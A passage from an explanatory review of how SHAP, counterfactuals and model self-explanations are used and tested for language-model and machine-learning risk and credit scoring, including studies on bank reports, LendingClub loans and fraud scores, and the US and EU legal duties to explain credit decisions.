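Chen and Guo consider these scores consistent with the banks' histories. Wells Fargo had years of regulatory trouble after its 2016 fake-accounts scandal, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023. But Chen and Guo attribute the collapse largely to losses from rising interest rates and a run on deposits, whereas the largest score went to credit. Both banks got an overall rating of 10, so the rating did not distinguish the bank that was about to fail. The prompt instructed GPT-5.2 to use the full scale, which probably contributed to this. It also instructed the model to give generic statements a zero, so the low scores for general risks are unsurprising.

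A more serious problem is that Chen and Guo did not remove any text in the bank examples. GPT-5.2 read the whole section and listed its ratings for every combination of headings in a single reply. The result is closer to a self-explanation than to SHAP, because it depends on the model's estimate of how it would rate a shorter text.

They did change the text for the shoe company Crocs, using its 2020 report as the baseline for its 2021 report. They asked GPT-5.2 to rate each combination of old and new text separately, which takes 64 calls for six headings. The overall risk rating rose by 5.33 on a scale from −10 to 10. Financial and accounting risks contributed 2.80 and company strategy 1.84, which fits the purchase of another shoe brand, HEYDUDE, and the debt that came with it. Economic risks contributed −0.70 as the pandemic eased.

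In all three examples, removing the top-ranked headings changed the rating much more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. This is weak evidence of fidelity, because Shapley values are averages of the effects of such removals. For the banks, GPT-5.2 only described the removals, which were not actually carried out.

### News and bank reports

*FinLLM-KG* (2026) uses a language model to score the sentiment of news articles for trading, with facts from the company's 10-K added to the prompt. It explains each sentiment score in two ways, using KernelSHAP to estimate each sentence's contribution while the added facts stay in place, and exact Shapley values to calculate each fact's contribution. The exact calculation needs only 16 prompts for four facts. The two methods start from different baselines, so a sentence and a fact that both have a value of 0.2 did not necessarily matter equally.

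*FinAI-BERT* (2025) applies SHAP to a classifier that finds sentences about AI in bank reports. It concludes that the model is faithful to the language because words such as "chatbot" and "machine learning" score highly. These scores show only that the explanation is plausible. Replacing "chatbot" with "branch" and rerunning the classifier would be a simple first test of fidelity.

### Language models as credit scorers

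AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, tested language models on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They listed 21 fields of each loan in a prompt and asked three open models how likely the borrower was to repay. For comparison, they trained LightGBM, a version of gradient-boosted trees, on the same kind of records. LightGBM ranked a repaid loan above a defaulted one 73% of the time, and the language models did so 61% to 67% of the time. The table shows the SHAP importance of some fields, estimated from 250 loans:

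| Field | LightGBM | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.013 | 0.079 | 0.065 | 0.025 |
| Sub-grade | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.004 |
| Length of loan | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Share of available credit in use | 0.018 | 0.044 | 0.021 | 0.005 |
| Annual income | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.014 |

The difference over grades may mean little, because a sub-grade such as A1 already contains the grade, A, and a model can get much the same information from either field. Loan length shows a clearer difference, since it mattered to LightGBM and hardly at all to the language models. Because the two grade fields overlap, SHAP can also create contradictory inputs. It replaces some fields with values from typical borrowers and keeps others, so a prompt can describe a loan with grade A and sub-grade G5.

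In a second study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues asked four models whether each field would have a positive, negative or neutral effect. They compared the replies with the direction of the SHAP values for loan repayment, company bankruptcy and the expiry of finance workers' licences. When the models also had to give a reason, average agreement ranged from 29% for Qwen to 57% for Gemma. Choosing randomly among the three replies would give about 33%.

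The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement. In the bankruptcy task, a "positive" effect meant that a field made bankruptcy more likely, but a model could easily take it to mean good for the company. When Qwen was not asked for a reason, it agreed with SHAP on only 3 of 20 bankruptcy fields. That is well below chance, as one would expect if it often reversed the sign.

Both studies treat SHAP's attributions as correct without testing their fidelity. The SHAP estimates came from four random orders of the fields, with five background cases for each masked record. AlMarri and colleagues report 440 model calls per loan, but their rule of two masked records per field in each order gives 840. A few dozen more calls per loan would be enough to test fidelity directly by changing the top-ranked fields and checking whether the predicted probability moves as SHAP implies.

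### Explaining the difference between two risk scores

A fraud analyst may want to know why one payment has a high risk score when similar payments do not. Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, compare each payment with up to ten of its nearest neighbours whose scores differ from its own by at least 0.2. XGBoost produces the scores, and SHAP explains XGBoost. The language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, only interprets the evidence and writes the report.

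If $A_i$ is the SHAP value of feature $i$ for the payment and $A_i^{(j)}$ its value for reference payment $j$, the contrast over $K$ references is

$$\Delta_i = A_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} A_i^{(j)} .$$

The contrasts add up to the gap between the payment's log-odds of fraud and the average for the references. In one case, the payment scored 0.93 and its references averaged 0.38. The amount had the largest SHAP value for the payment, but it also raised the references' scores, so it accounted for little of the gap. The main differences came from the customer's average spending over one and seven days.

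The rule for choosing references allows them to score higher or lower than the payment being explained. A payment with a score of 0.5 could have some references at 0.2 and others at 0.8, and the contributions measured against the two groups would partly cancel when averaged. Comparing the payment with each group separately would avoid this.

Dou and Cao ran the workflow 900 times on simulated payments, and every report passed an automatic check of its claims against the recorded evidence. The check did not test whether the reports would help an analyst make better decisions. Without the workflow's instructions, the same language model used SHAP in 53% of 900 runs and chose references that met the rule in 2%. The model was not given the rule, so the 2% mostly shows that it did not happen to meet an arbitrary threshold.

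### Reasons an applicant can use

A refused applicant needs the actual reasons to spot errors or discrimination, and needs to know what change would lead to approval. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows how a list of the highest Shapley values can fail to provide either. Suppose a short credit history and high credit use together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect, so credit history and credit use get 2 each, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting the credit-use figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed item, but the notice gives the applicant no reason to check that figure.

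Leave-one-out would find this error, but it would give two problems a score of zero if either was enough to trigger the same penalty.

The reasons also depend on which approved applicant is used for comparison. Suppose each percentage point of credit use adds 0.05 to the log-odds and each missed payment adds 0.5. An applicant has 60% credit use and three missed payments. Compared with an excellent applicant, who has 10% credit use and no missed payments, credit use contributes 2.5 and missed payments 1.5. Compared with someone who only just qualified, with 50% credit use and one missed payment, credit use contributes 0.5 and missed payments 1.0, so missed payments become the main reason. Shanklin and colleagues favour comparison with applicants who only just qualified because it relates to the standard that the applicant failed to meet.

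Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measured how often lists of up to four reasons included something useful. They defined a feature's responsiveness as the share of feasible changes to it that would lead to approval. The table gives their results for logistic regression on three credit data sets, as percentages of refused applicants:

| Data set | One change could bring approval | SHAP listed such a feature | LIME listed such a feature |
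|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home-equity loans | 41.0% | 22.7% | 7.3% |
| German Credit | 74.2% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 34.5% |

On the FICO data, SHAP gave a usable reason to about 55% of the refused applicants for whom one existed, and LIME to 18%. For 22.2% of refused applicants, no feasible change would have led to approval. These results come from small tabular models, but a language model that scores loan records could produce the same problem.

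A counterfactual explains a decision by showing what would have changed it, but that change may be impossible. In an invented case from Cheon and colleagues, a model approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. For a 65-year-old who already has the savings, the only counterfactual is being under 60. A search limited to fields that people can change finds no counterfactual, and the lender should then avoid implying that saving more would help.

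Advice to a loan applicant can mislead even when it is feasible. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) gives the example of an applicant told that an account balance of $14,000 would bring approval, and warns that the natural reading of such advice can be wrong for a complex model. Cheon and colleagues found real examples in an XGBoost model. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit and would have gained approval by cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another would have gained approval only by earning less. A lender should therefore test a range of values around the suggested one before advising the applicant.

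A lender cannot rely on a language model's counterfactuals without checking them. When Mayne and colleagues asked models for minimal edits to income records that would change the answer, most of the edits failed to change it.

### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give people they refuse the "principal reasons" for the decision in an adverse-action notice, and Regulation B sets out the details. The official comments on the regulation do not prescribe a single method for selecting the reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that one example in the comments compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score, and that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. Everyone who is refused must get reasons, but for some applicants no change would help, so a lender can't replace the reasons with a list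 of helpful changes and would have to give any such list separately.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B in April 2026. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Final Rule on Credit Unchanged From Industry-Supported Proposal*, the amendments took effect on 21 July and concern disparate impact (rules that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group), the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes. They do not remove the duty to give reasons. The CFPB also withdrew several guidance documents in 2025, so lenders that rely on its 2022 and 2023 circulars about adverse-action notices should check whether these are still in force, though the duty does not depend on them.

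In the European Union, Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that rely on certain high-risk systems. These include systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, so a bank cannot pass this duty on to the company that built its model. Article 86 does not specify an explanation method.

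The starting date of Article 86 is less clear. It was originally 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for this group of high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* specifies that the postponed requirements are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them is in the postponed part. A lender that waits until December 2027 to comply therefore takes a legal risk.

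Bank supervisors are instead concerned with whether a bank understands and controls the models it uses. According to Chen and Guo, the model-risk handbook of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, calls for interpretable models and clear, concise explanations of their predictions. A SHAP chart may help with this, but a supervisor should not accept one without further tests, because a developer can build a model so that SHAP does not reveal its use of race or gender.
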